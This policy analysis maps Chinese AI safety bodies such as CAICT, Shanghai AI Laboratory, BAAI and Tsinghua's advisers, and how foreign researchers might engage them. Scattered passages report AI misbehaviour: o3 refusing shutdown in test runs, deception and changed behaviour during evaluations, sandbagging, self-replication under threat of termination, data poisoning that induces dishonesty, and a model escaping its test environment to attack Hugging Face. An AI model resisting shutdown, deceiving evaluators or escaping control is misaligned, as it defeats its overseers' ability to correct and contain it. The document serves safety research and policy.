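CAICT began its safety benchmark in early 2024 with seven Chinese models and one foreign model, Meta's Llama 2. The first round used 7,343 questions on twelve subjects, including dangerous chemicals, corporate secrets, religious bias and "anti-human tendencies". Each model received a responsibility score, which counted only accurate and appropriate answers, and a safety score, which also counted refusals.

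CAICT's most worrying results came from its evaluations of 15 open-source coding models, released in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Concordia AI reported that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

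CAICT kept most of these results anonymous, so a customer can't tell which models did badly. Companies may cooperate only if their results are anonymous, but anonymity makes the findings hard to check. Outside researchers would need CAICT's questions and scoring rules to repeat the tests on downloaded copies of the same models.

Other tests cover reliability and content. CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, puts the rate of hallucination, or made-up output, above 10% for current language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new content security risk. The benchmark's "bottom lines and red lines" include politically sensitive material. CAICT's researchers acknowledge that Chinese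 evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions.

The benchmark now has more than a million test items and over 30 partner organisations. Version 2.0, from 2025, has five parts. A test of deception or resistance to shutdown would fit in the part on frontier risks.

### Loss of control as a "medium-low" priority

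In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report that proposes ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Concordia AI's summary gives these rankings:

| Priority | Risks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe risks that current systems already pose | Serious and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Less serious, but likely and involving mature technology |
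| Medium-low | Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, or its becoming self-aware | Extremely serious, but unlikely soon and involving immature technology |
| Low | Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage, among others | Limited threat so far |

CAICT said that loss of control deserves long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its report doesn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance.

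The ranking depends partly on likelihood, so a researcher could argue for moving at least part of the risk up the table by presenting evidence that models already in use resist shutdown. CAICT's staff know some of this evidence. In the January report, they listed refusal to shut down, deception and changed behaviour during evaluations among the problems of today's advanced models. They cited an experiment by Palisade Research, a US non-profit, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in seven of 100 runs. Directly after these examples, they wrote that research on superintelligence is moving from theory into early practice.

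The ranking is also a year old. TC260's Framework 3.0 has since treated such behaviour as a current problem for people who test and control AI, and CAICT may now rank it higher.

### The AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024 the alliance published a set of voluntary promises, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Companies that sign agree to do six things:

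1. Appoint a leader and specialised teams for AI safety, and manage risks throughout development and deployment.
2. Test models before release or update, including by red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave.
3. Protect training data and users' data.
4. Secure the hardware and software on which the systems run, and prepare for incidents.
5. Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities and limitations.
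6. Study frontier risks, including uncontrollable elements in AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

The first 17 signatories were all Chinese and included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and China Mobile. By January 2026 the number had risen to 22.

The text closely resembles the commitments that mostly Western companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical language and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one. However, the Seoul signatories promised to define red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed them. The Chinese commitments only ask companies to set "realistic safety risk baselines", which a company could do without deciding at what point it would stop.

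No outside body appears to check whether companies comply. In July 2025, 18 of them disclosed 43 examples of their practices, such as how they organise their safety teams, carry out red-teaming and respond to emergencies. That is fewer than three examples per company for six commitments, although one example could cover several. In its January report, CAICT suggested that the industry might in future use test environments or third parties to verify the disclosures.

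Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, treat compliance as a key indicator of how seriously Chinese developers take safety. They say DeepSeek was missing from a second, slightly expanded round of commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025. A reader disputes this in a comment below the article, saying the second round was only a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign. CAICT's January report gives the reader some support, since it describes publishing a "framework" and mentions no signatories. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that the company had lost interest.

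A researcher could do some of the missing checking from abroad. Many signatories release open models with public documentation, so anyone can compare what a company promised to disclose with what it published, or test whether its latest model resists simple attacks. CAICT might welcome such work if it were presented as a method for the whole industry. An exposé of one company would probably also embarrass CAICT, which runs the scheme.

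### What foreigners have done with CAICT

Publishing is the best-documented form of access and also the easiest. CAICT's January report relies heavily on foreign work. It describes three ways to catch models that hide their behaviour: misleading a model about whether it is being tested, setting traps that look like ordinary tasks, and monitoring its written reasoning. All three come from foreign groups, among them Anthropic, Apollo Research, OpenAI and LASR Labs. ChinAI found that CAICT also used a paper on jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) from CISPA, a German research centre. Nothing suggests that these groups had to lobby CAICT. Their work was public and useful for a problem CAICT was writing about.

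CAICT's staff also contribute to international reports. Liu Bo of CAICT and foreign safety researchers are among the contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. Guo Sumin and Hu Naying of CAICT contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led. Contributors to that report may have supplied text or only comments, so a shared credit doesn't prove close collaboration, but foreign researchers can use the credits to identify people at CAICT who work on international safety questions. Wei Kai of CAICT also works on these questions and is among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association.

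Foreign ideas have also reached CAICT through an intermediary, Concordia AI. In 2024 the two worked together through the alliance to collect good practices for managing frontier risks. Their list included model evaluations, protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and what appears to be a Chinese version of the "responsible scaling" policies that Anthropic and other foreign developers had introduced.

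For the other ways a foreigner might get involved, the evidence is thinner.

| Activity | Reason to think it possible | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the alliance or a working group | It has groups on safety governance, ethics, and policy and law | Whether it admits foreign organisations, or only their Chinese subsidiaries |
| Supplying a benchmark | CAICT already has over 30 partners and tested a foreign model in 2024 | Whether any partner is foreign, and who would control the questions |
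| Applying for a research project | An MIIT laboratory inside CAICT held an open call in 2024 | Whether foreigners are eligible |
| Talking to staff at an event | Yu Xiaohui spoke about the security of models and agents at the Boao Forum in March 2026 | Whether a short conversation would lead anywhere |
| Meeting staff at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms | CAICT follows the ITU's work on the security of AI agents | Which CAICT staff attend |

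GMT8 Press' *AI companies need to actively strengthen the security reinforcement of technologies* (2026) reported Yu's speech at Boao, an annual conference on Hainan island for politicians and business leaders. The ITU may suit a technical researcher better. Its security study group held a workshop in July 2025 on AI agents and how to verify their identity. CAICT described the workshop in its January report but did not say whether its own staff attended, so it makes sense to check the speaker list before travelling to a similar event.

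Working with the alliance's ethics group requires particular caution because its panel of guiding experts consists almost entirely of scholars from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities with especially close ties to the Chinese military. Many foreign universities would not let their staff work with such a panel.

A foreign researcher who wants to supply a benchmark can at least cite CAICT's 2023 report on large models. In it, CAICT recommended bringing together experts from various countries to "jointly explore testing and evaluation methods", provided they respect each side's cultural diversity and "political security". A self-contained test, with published code and a Chinese version of the questions, would be easiest for CAICT to adopt without a formal partnership. The researcher would have to accept that CAICT might run it alongside tests for political content.

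### How much influence CAICT has

The strongest evidence of influence comes from rules the CAC issued. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the alliance led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted a self-discipline pledge for the industry. According to Singer, these recommendations became the foundation of China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He doesn't compare the texts in detail, so it is hard to tell how much of either regulation came from the alliance. But the sequence is encouraging for anyone who works with CAICT, because the ideas went from a voluntary document to binding rules within a few years. Singer thinks the 2024 commitments could likewise foreshadow regulation.

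Qiaochu Zhang's *Navigating the In‐Between Space* (2025) examines CAICT and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a foreign-policy institute at Tsinghua University. The study treats AI governance as the work of several "communities of practice", groups of people who share a field and learn from one another. Zhang argues that both institutes gain influence as "boundary brokers", who carry ideas between officials, companies and academics. They connect these groups with foreign experts only "in some cases". The two institutes exert influence in somewhat different ways because they are different kinds of organisation and relate differently to the government.

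This fits what CAICT does through the alliance, but a study of two prominent institutes can't show how typical they are. An institute that acts as a broker between communities can also pass on a foreign proposal that the ministry then ignores. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study by MERICS, a German research institute on China, finds that Chinese think tanks face increasingly tight limits on what they can discuss, even as they seek more foreign partners. CAICT's staff may therefore be willing to meet foreigners but unable to say what MIIT thinks.

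CAICT also serves a ministry whose main interest in AI is industrial. When the alliance met in February 2026, an MIIT official called manufacturing the main battlefield for AI, according to GMT8 Press' *The 16th plenary meeting of the Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (2026). The CAC still leads on binding rules. It was the first of five bodies to sign the April 2026 regulation on AI companions, and MIIT was third, according to the industry weekly *网信产业动态周报* (2026). But MIIT leads on ethics reviews, so CAICT can probably influence those rules more directly.

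CAICT is therefore unlikely to make a foreign researcher's shutdown test for AI agents compulsory. But it could show that the test works on Chinese products at a reasonable cost, which is evidence TC260's drafters need. China Mobile, which leads the drafting of the mandatory agent standard, signed the safety commitments and was among the companies CAICT thanked for help with its January report. If CAICT ran the test on a dozen Chinese agents, the results would have a good chance of reaching the drafters.

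## Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Unlike CAICT, which tests models that other organisations have built, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) both build and test models. Both get most of their funding from the government and have senior scientists who have warned about severe risks from AI, which makes them natural contacts for a foreign safety researcher.

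In 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) looked fairly similar as contacts for foreign safety researchers. Since then the Shanghai laboratory has moved closer to the people who write AI rules, while BAAI has become less visible in safety policy.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and its safety research

The Shanghai city government funds the laboratory, founded in 2020, and the central government may also contribute, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the computer vision company SenseTime, directed the laboratory until his death in late 2023. His successor, Zhou Bowen, worked at IBM for many years and now also chairs WG9, TC260's working group on AI safety. The US government has sanctioned SenseTime over surveillance in Xinjiang, and the company shares some staff with the laboratory, so a foreign university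 may ask about the connection before it approves a joint project.

The laboratory is best known abroad for its InternLM language models. By 2024 it had also published several safety benchmarks, although safety isn't its stated purpose. SALAD-Bench covers manipulation as well as help with weapons and cyberattacks. MM-SafetyBench showed that a model is more likely to answer a dangerous question, such as how to make a bomb, if the user adds a related picture. FLAMES tests models in Chinese and counts traditional values such as harmony and benevolence as part of morality, so a foreign researcher might want to use only some of it.

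Zhou's best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law", which he presented at the World AI Conference in 2024. It holds that safety should keep pace with capability, following the diagonal on a graph of the two. Zhou thought safety was lagging. His diagram resembled an earlier one from METR, a US group that evaluates AI systems. He also described three stages of safety research. The first covers current methods, such as training models on human feedback. In the second, researchers would intervene directly in a model's inner workings. The third, "reflectable AI", is so vague that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* could not work out which methods he had in mind.

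At the 2025 conference, Zhou announced SafeWork, a collection of the laboratory's projects that Concordia AI described in its newsletter. One project uses formal verification, or mathematical proof, to check code written by AI agents. Another is a model trained to reason about safety before it answers. The most useful project for outsiders is a framework for managing severe risks.

### The risk framework written with Concordia AI

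Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a non-binding guideline for companies that develop general-purpose models. AI45Lab's web page for the framework divides the risks into four groups: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, which arise when society adopts AI faster than its institutions adapt. Loss of control includes a gradual decline in human oversight and AI systems that actively undermine it.

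Under the framework, a developer judges a danger by where the model operates, where the threat comes from and which abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can copy itself is more worrying if it has access to other computers and tends to resist shutdown. The developer then sets two thresholds. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to it.

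These lines create three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone as usual if they keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. In the red zone, they should suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk. This is stricter than the safety commitments CAICT promotes.

Shanghai AI Lab's technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers and found that none crossed a red line.

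| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking exercises and carrying out attacks unaided | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy of itself on other machines | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
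| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure or underperforming on purpose | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge and correcting faulty laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

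The biological and chemical result is the least certain. The laboratory said it would need a detailed study of possible threats before it could claim more. It also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling among newer models.

According to the newsletter Import AI, these findings resembled those of Western laboratories, and Elmgren and colleagues wrote that the evaluations built on global best practice. This is encouraging for foreign researchers, because the laboratory's staff probably think about safety in similar enough terms to understand their tests without much explanation.

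In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) re-examined five of the risk areas using 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American. They found that bad examples making up just 1–5% of the training data could make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects. They also found that agents that save memories and build their own tools can pick up unsafe habits as they do so, and that reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. A new training method reduced the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62%.

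One of the new tests examines whether a model will copy itself to other machines under repeated threats of termination. This is especially relevant to the shutdown test that a foreign researcher might propose for TC260's agent standard, so the laboratory already has people working on part of that problem.

Some of the reassuring results are out of date, particularly on cyber offence. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment that year and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its own risk monitoring platform. The risk overview in version 1.5 also leaves out the zones, so readers can't easily tell from it how much closer the newer models had come to a red line.

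Concordia AI has continued this kind of work with Z.AI, the developer also known as Zhipu. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and modify. Helping write the framework made Z.AI's staff think about the details, though the company may still not follow it.

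### OpenCompass

OpenCompass is the laboratory's platform for comparing AI models. It runs models through the same tests with standard settings, then scores and ranks them. The laboratory released the code in July 2023. In 2024 the project had more than ten times as many GitHub stars as FlagEval, BAAI's rival platform. Stars are a rough measure of popularity, since people can use a program without starring it.

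The platform now covers hundreds of benchmarks, according to Graylin and colleagues, including many for Chinese and for models that handle images. Most measure ability, but in 2024 the platform also had six safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Adversarial GLUE, which tests resistance to certain attacks. None of the safety benchmarks with public documentation addressed loss of control, so such tests would have filled a gap.

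The laboratory also uses foreign tools. For the 2025 report, it combined OpenCompass with Inspect, an open-source program from Britain's AI Security Institute that is well suited to testing agents. The report's hacking exercises came from CyBench, a benchmark developed at Stanford University. Because the laboratory's staff already know Inspect, a researcher could write a shutdown test for it and publish the code, and the staff could run the test without signing an agreement or asking permission.

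### How the laboratory's work reaches policymakers

Zhou's position at WG9 is the laboratory's most direct link to the drafting of safety standards, but the laboratory also has older links. In 2023 its assistant director, Qiao Yu, became the leader of a national group on standards for large models, whose seven members included China Mobile. The laboratory also leads a working group on safety evaluations in the China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry body managed by the CAC. In 2024 that working group's members included CNCERT.

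China Mobile and CNCERT are two of the three organisations drafting the mandatory agent standard. If these contacts are still active, the laboratory could tell both organisations about a shutdown test through people who already know its work. But those people may not be the ones writing the standard, and both organisations have many other partners.

The laboratory also works with local authorities. Shanghai's internet regulator proposed a guide to evaluating models that handle several kinds of media, and the laboratory helped draft it. A research institute under the Ministry of Public Security was among the other drafters. In July 2024 the laboratory and the city government announced a Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* speculated that the new laboratory might be aiming to become China's official AI safety institute, but China formed a network of institutions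 instead.

Officials have noticed the laboratory's ideas. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the NDRC, singled out the 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of frontier safety thinking. In June 2026 Zhou wrote in the CAC's official magazine that China should stop treating AI safety as an afterthought. According to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he complained that companies build models first and add safeguards later. The regulator's staff may well read an article in that magazine. But neither the praise nor the article shows that officials have changed a rule because of the laboratory's research.

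### Skill without legal power

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, who contributed to work by Graylin and colleagues, thinks Shanghai AI Laboratory may be China's most technically capable evaluator of frontier models. After hearing Zhou speak at the 2026 World AI Conference, Triolo described a plan to test models and agents throughout their development, combining measures of ability and safety.

The laboratory has much of the skill of a national evaluator but seems to lack the mandate. Triolo sees little public evidence that it has the legal power to demand models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other developers before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

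Its own tests are consistent with this, since all the models named in the 2025 and 2026 reports were ones it could obtain once they were available. Such testing can show that a model on the market is dangerous, but it comes too late to stop the release. The laboratory's lack of power matters less to a foreign researcher who wants to develop a better test, since the laboratory can do that without special access. Making companies take the test also requires persuading TC260 or the CAC.

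One objection to giving the laboratory more authority is that it trains models that compete with the ones it would judge. A bad score for Alibaba could make InternLM look better, and companies would have good reason not to give an unreleased model to a competitor. The laboratory is also a government-backed institution with commercial interests, as Triolo notes, so it could come under pressure to protect a favoured company even if its researchers did not want to.

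Building models arguably teaches people how to test them. An evaluator who only types questions into a finished chatbot can easily miss problems. People who train large models know how much test results depend on the way a model generates its answers, and how further training can alter its behaviour. They are also more likely to notice when a model has seen the test questions during training. Triolo argues that outsiders struggle to gain experience with a model's internal data and earlier versions.

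This explains why the laboratory is good at evaluation, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, which Triolo mentions as independent evaluators, have developed considerable skill without selling frontier models. Independence has drawbacks too, because they depend heavily on developers for access. A sensible compromise would be for the laboratory to design tests and another body to run them when the result has legal consequences.

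The laboratory avoided one form of the conflict, grading its own models, by leaving its Intern models out of both reports. As a result, readers can't compare them with the models that were tested. Thirteen of the 18 models in the 2025 report were open, so outsiders can repeat many of the tests. A foreign partner could suggest also testing an Intern model, with both sides publishing the code and results.

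### BAAI and its safety work

The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund BAAI, a non-profit institute also known by its Chinese name, Zhiyuan. In 2024 *Chinese AISI Counterparts* listed Huang Tiejun as its dean and Zhang Hongjiang as chairman. Both had expressed concern about extreme risks from AI. Their titles may have changed since.

Huang co-wrote the 2021 paper about self-improving AI with Gao Wen and others, although he did not list BAAI as his affiliation. The paper warns that an AI might behave as people intend only until they can no longer switch it off. It also warns that an AI with the goal of making people smile could stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. To reduce such risks, it recommends making AI easier to interpret, standardising its development and cooperating internationally. It repeatedly links loss of control to machine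 consciousness, but Yoshua Bengio and some other Western scientists don't think an AI would have to be conscious for people to lose control of it.

BAAI has focused less on these risks in its FlagEval platform, which mainly measures ability. In 2024, the platform's category for safety and values included tests of whether a model would help with cyberattacks or reveal private information, as well as tests for content that slandered the Communist Party or harmed the national image. FlagEval had no tests for escaping human control.

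BAAI has been more important as a convener. In 2019 it brought together Tsinghua, Peking University and an industry group that included Alibaba and Tencent to write the Beijing AI Principles. The principles called for continuous research on the risks of superintelligence, well before ChatGPT made the subject popular. In 2024 BAAI co-hosted a meeting of Chinese and foreign scientists in Beijing on catastrophic risks from AI.

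### The BAAI conference

Foreign researchers are most likely to meet BAAI at its conference, held in Beijing every June. In 2023 and 2024 the conference had a forum on AI safety, where the speakers included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Chris Olah of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They and their Chinese colleagues discussed technical subjects, such as how people can supervise systems whose work they don't fully understand, and company policies on dangerous capabilities.

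The 2026 conference opened on 12 June and drew more than 10,000 people in person and over 5 million viewers online, according to a promotional release on Barchart (2026). Over the years, the conference has hosted 14 winners of the Turing Award, computer science's leading prize. One of them, Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, spoke in 2026 about combining reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards, with brain research. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) listed AI safety among the conference's subjects.

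Whitfield Diffie, an American pioneer of cryptography, also gave a keynote. HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026) seems to say that his subject was AI safety, but *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and given his field, he may have talked about cybersecurity. A researcher who wants to speak about loss of control should ask to see the session's programme before accepting an invitation.

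These speakers had a large audience, but they did not necessarily advise BAAI. A talk usually lasts less than an hour, and the organisers may have invited the speaker because they are famous. Someone with a new test would probably gain more from a small meeting with BAAI's evaluation team the day before or after.

### BAAI's policy role since 2024

BAAI still has the city's support. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at the opening of BAAI's 2025 conference, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). He talked about AI as a driver of industrial change, which is stronger evidence of BAAI's role in the city's economic plans than of its influence on safety rules.

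BAAI had several formal roles in safety in 2024. It was a vice-chair of an expert committee at the China Cyberspace Security Association, alongside the Shanghai laboratory, and a member of the evaluation group that the laboratory leads. It had also contributed to at least three national AI standards, two of them on large pre-trained models.

Triolo's 2026 account suggests that other institutions have moved ahead of BAAI. He credits Shanghai with building the technical tools for evaluation and Beijing with deciding which risks to evaluate. The Beijing institutions he means are Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and his account of the safety network doesn't mention BAAI. He was reporting from a conference in Shanghai, though, where BAAI may have been less visible.

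BAAI's policy role has therefore probably shrunk relative to the Shanghai laboratory's, mainly because the laboratory has gained so much. It is uncertain whether BAAI has less influence than it had in 2024. Its conference has grown, but that doesn't necessarily bring more influence over policy.

### What foreigners can do at each laboratory

The two laboratories offer different ways to get involved:

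| Activity | Shanghai AI Laboratory | BAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conference talks | US and Japanese researchers spoke at a joint forum in March 2026 | Barto and Diffie spoke in June 2026 |
| Joint statements | Its scientists signed one with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio in July 2025 | Its staff signed three with foreign scientists by late 2024 |
| Shared benchmarks | Already uses CyBench and Inspect | Has open-source code for FlagEval |
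| Joint papers | Wrote the 2025 framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation | Recent foreign co-authors on safety would need checking |
| International standards | Foreigners can't easily join WG9, which Zhou chairs | Lin Yonghua chaired an IEEE group on model evaluation in 2024 |
| Jobs, visiting posts and advisory seats | Ask about eligibility and funding | Ask the same, and get legal advice first |

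The University of Hong Kong's data science institute (HKU IDS) and the laboratory organised the two-day March 2026 forum in Shanghai. HKU IDS's *Hong Kong–Shanghai AI Forum 2026* reports more than 26 speakers from the United States, Japan, Hong Kong and mainland China. The forum covered science, AI agents and education, so a safety researcher could have fitted in a talk on controlling agents.

Zhou also appears at events that others organise. In July 2026 he took part in Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai, as did Bengio and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson. The year before, he was on a panel at the World AI Conference with Russell and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. Researchers may be able to meet him at such events, but those with a technical proposal may get further with the scientists who run the evaluations. The 2025 report gives an email address for questions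 about the work, and version 1.5 lists 21 authors.

The IEEE group is the most unusual point of access at BAAI. IEEE, an international engineering association based in the United States, lets foreign experts take part in many of its standards groups, although some accept only organisations. Lin, then BAAI's chief engineer, was leading work on a standard for evaluating the versatility, intelligence, efficiency and safety of large language models. A foreign researcher could propose a safety measure there without joining a Chinese committee. It would be sensible to check first that the group is still active and still led by Lin.

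BAAI has been on the US Entity List since March 2025, which makes sharing controlled technology with it risky for many foreign researchers. A public talk is much simpler than a joint project involving unpublished code.

The Shanghai laboratory is the better first choice for a shutdown test. The researcher could publish an Inspect version of the test with results for several open models, then write to the version 1.5 authors and propose comparing it with their self-replication test. If the laboratory got similar results, Zhou or his colleagues could present them to WG9 as their own findings, which would probably influence the group more than a paper from abroad.

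## Policy advisers at Tsinghua and Peking University

Someone has to explain to officials why a test of dangerous AI behaviour matters, and in China that person is often a professor. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest describe academics as a main route for policy ideas. These academics bring technical knowledge and news of foreign debates, and some of them advise senior Party leaders. The best-known group works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Nearby Peking University also has strong AI researchers, but their part in policymaking is harder to document.

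### Why officials listen to professors

Officials often need technical help. Sheehan wrote in 2023 that when staff of the CAC, the internet regulator, first met companies to discuss the algorithms the companies had registered, the staff reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the companies resorted to metaphors. Companies can explain their own products, but they usually have more at stake in the resulting rules than professors do.

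AI is also a new subject for regulators. Ministries and state-owned companies haven't spent decades defending their positions on it, so outsiders have more room to propose ideas than in an older field. Some of those ideas come from abroad. Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act before China wrote its own rules, but the EU moved too slowly.

Professors work under political limits, however. Under China's Higher Education Law, the president of a public university serves under the leadership of its Party committee. Singer and colleagues add that the presidents are generally Party officials themselves, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. The Party doesn't necessarily approve every paper, and its control probably matters most when a foreigner wants something that carries the university's name, such as a joint centre or a formal agreement.

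How freely professors can speak also depends on the subject. They can discuss whether an AI agent obeys a stop command much more freely than what a chatbot should say about Chinese politics.

### Xue Lan and the 2021 ethics norms

Xue Lan, who studies public policy and crisis management, has the clearest link to government of anyone at Tsinghua. According to HKU's *The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026*, he is a counsellor (an advisory post) of the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. He is also a non-resident fellow at Brookings, a US think tank. His Chinese titles show that he can reach officials, but not what he tells them or how often they act on his advice.

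The expert committee's 2021 ethics norms are the best evidence of what his advice has produced. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated them as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). They consist of six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

Besides its famous phrase about keeping AI under human control, the requirement on control gives people specific rights to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with an AI and "terminate AI system operations at any time". A foreign researcher with a shutdown test for AI agents could cite this passage, because the test measures whether people can exercise the last of these rights in practice.

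The norms had no penalties and no stated means of enforcement. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, still saw them as a step forward. She told the *South China Morning Post* (*Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines*) that the government had previously offered only high-level principles on AI ethics.

It is hard to say how much the committee's wording influenced China's leaders. Xi repeated it in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a US research group that warns about superintelligence. But the phrase had been in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative since 2023, so he may have been quoting his own policy.

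The idea may even have started with Xi, who called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in a 2018 speech, before the science ministry, MOST, set up Xue's committee in February 2019. The committee plausibly took a slogan that was then largely about national control of the technology and gave it a more specific meaning, that a person must be able to stop the machine. That would be real but modest influence.

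Chairing the committee may also count for less now than it did in 2021, because MOST has lost ground in domestic AI regulation.

### What I-AIIG does

Xue also heads the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which Tsinghua approved in April 2020. Its stated aims are to increase Tsinghua's "policy leadership" and to give intellectual support to China's part in global AI governance. It is the natural first contact for foreign researchers with proposals about rules or international cooperation.

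The institute also works on domestic rules. In 2023 Sheehan praised its reports for drawing lessons for China from how other countries regulate algorithms. He named Xue and his Tsinghua colleague Liang Zheng among the notable scholars in the field. I-AIIG's scholars also sit on the MOST committee.

In 2024 Xue and two co-authors recommended that countries combine competition with cooperation on AI governance. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek's summary, the paper suggested building trust through public reporting and peer review. A plan for Chinese and foreign laboratories to run the same shutdown test and check each other's results would fit that approach well, so it might interest him.

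Another Tsinghua professor, Chen Tianhao, helped write the model AI law that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published in 2024. He explained that a company offering an AI service would not share the developer's liability if it had met its own duties, such as labelling AI-generated content. The drafters took this rule from recent decisions of the Guangzhou Internet Court. A Chinese legal scholar may find a Chinese court case more useful than the foreign evidence that foreign researchers tend to cite.

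Xue has a long public record on frontier risks. In a 2024 article in *Science*, he, Andrew Yao and many foreign scientists warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He was also the lead drafter of a paper in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good.

In April 2026 Xue and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance joined a discussion on Capitol Hill by video, at the invitation of US Senator Bernie Sanders. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript. Xue called international efforts fragmented and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitics. He said China tries to regulate quickly, accepts that its rules will have gaps and updates them later. He also said regulators should avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear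 danger to the public interest.

Xue said that "we" had organised a group of Chinese companies at the 2025 World AI Conference and that they had signed an updated version of the safety commitments that CAICT promotes, but CAICT's report mentions a framework and no signatories. If Xue is right, he or his colleagues can bring together AI companies as well as officials, which would help a researcher who wants several developers to try a test.

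### Fu Ying and CISS

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a better choice for questions about war, crises and relations with the United States. Its head, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and the center has held long-running talks with US think tanks on AI and national security.

In 2019, Fu led the development of a set of AI principles, including one that AI should be safe and controllable. In a February 2025 article in the *South China Morning Post*, she discussed the safety of current applications and possible risks from future systems. She wanted the major AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry.

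She also disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu granted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Many of China's leading developers release open models, so a foreigner who proposes restricting such models can expect this objection at CISS and probably elsewhere in Beijing.

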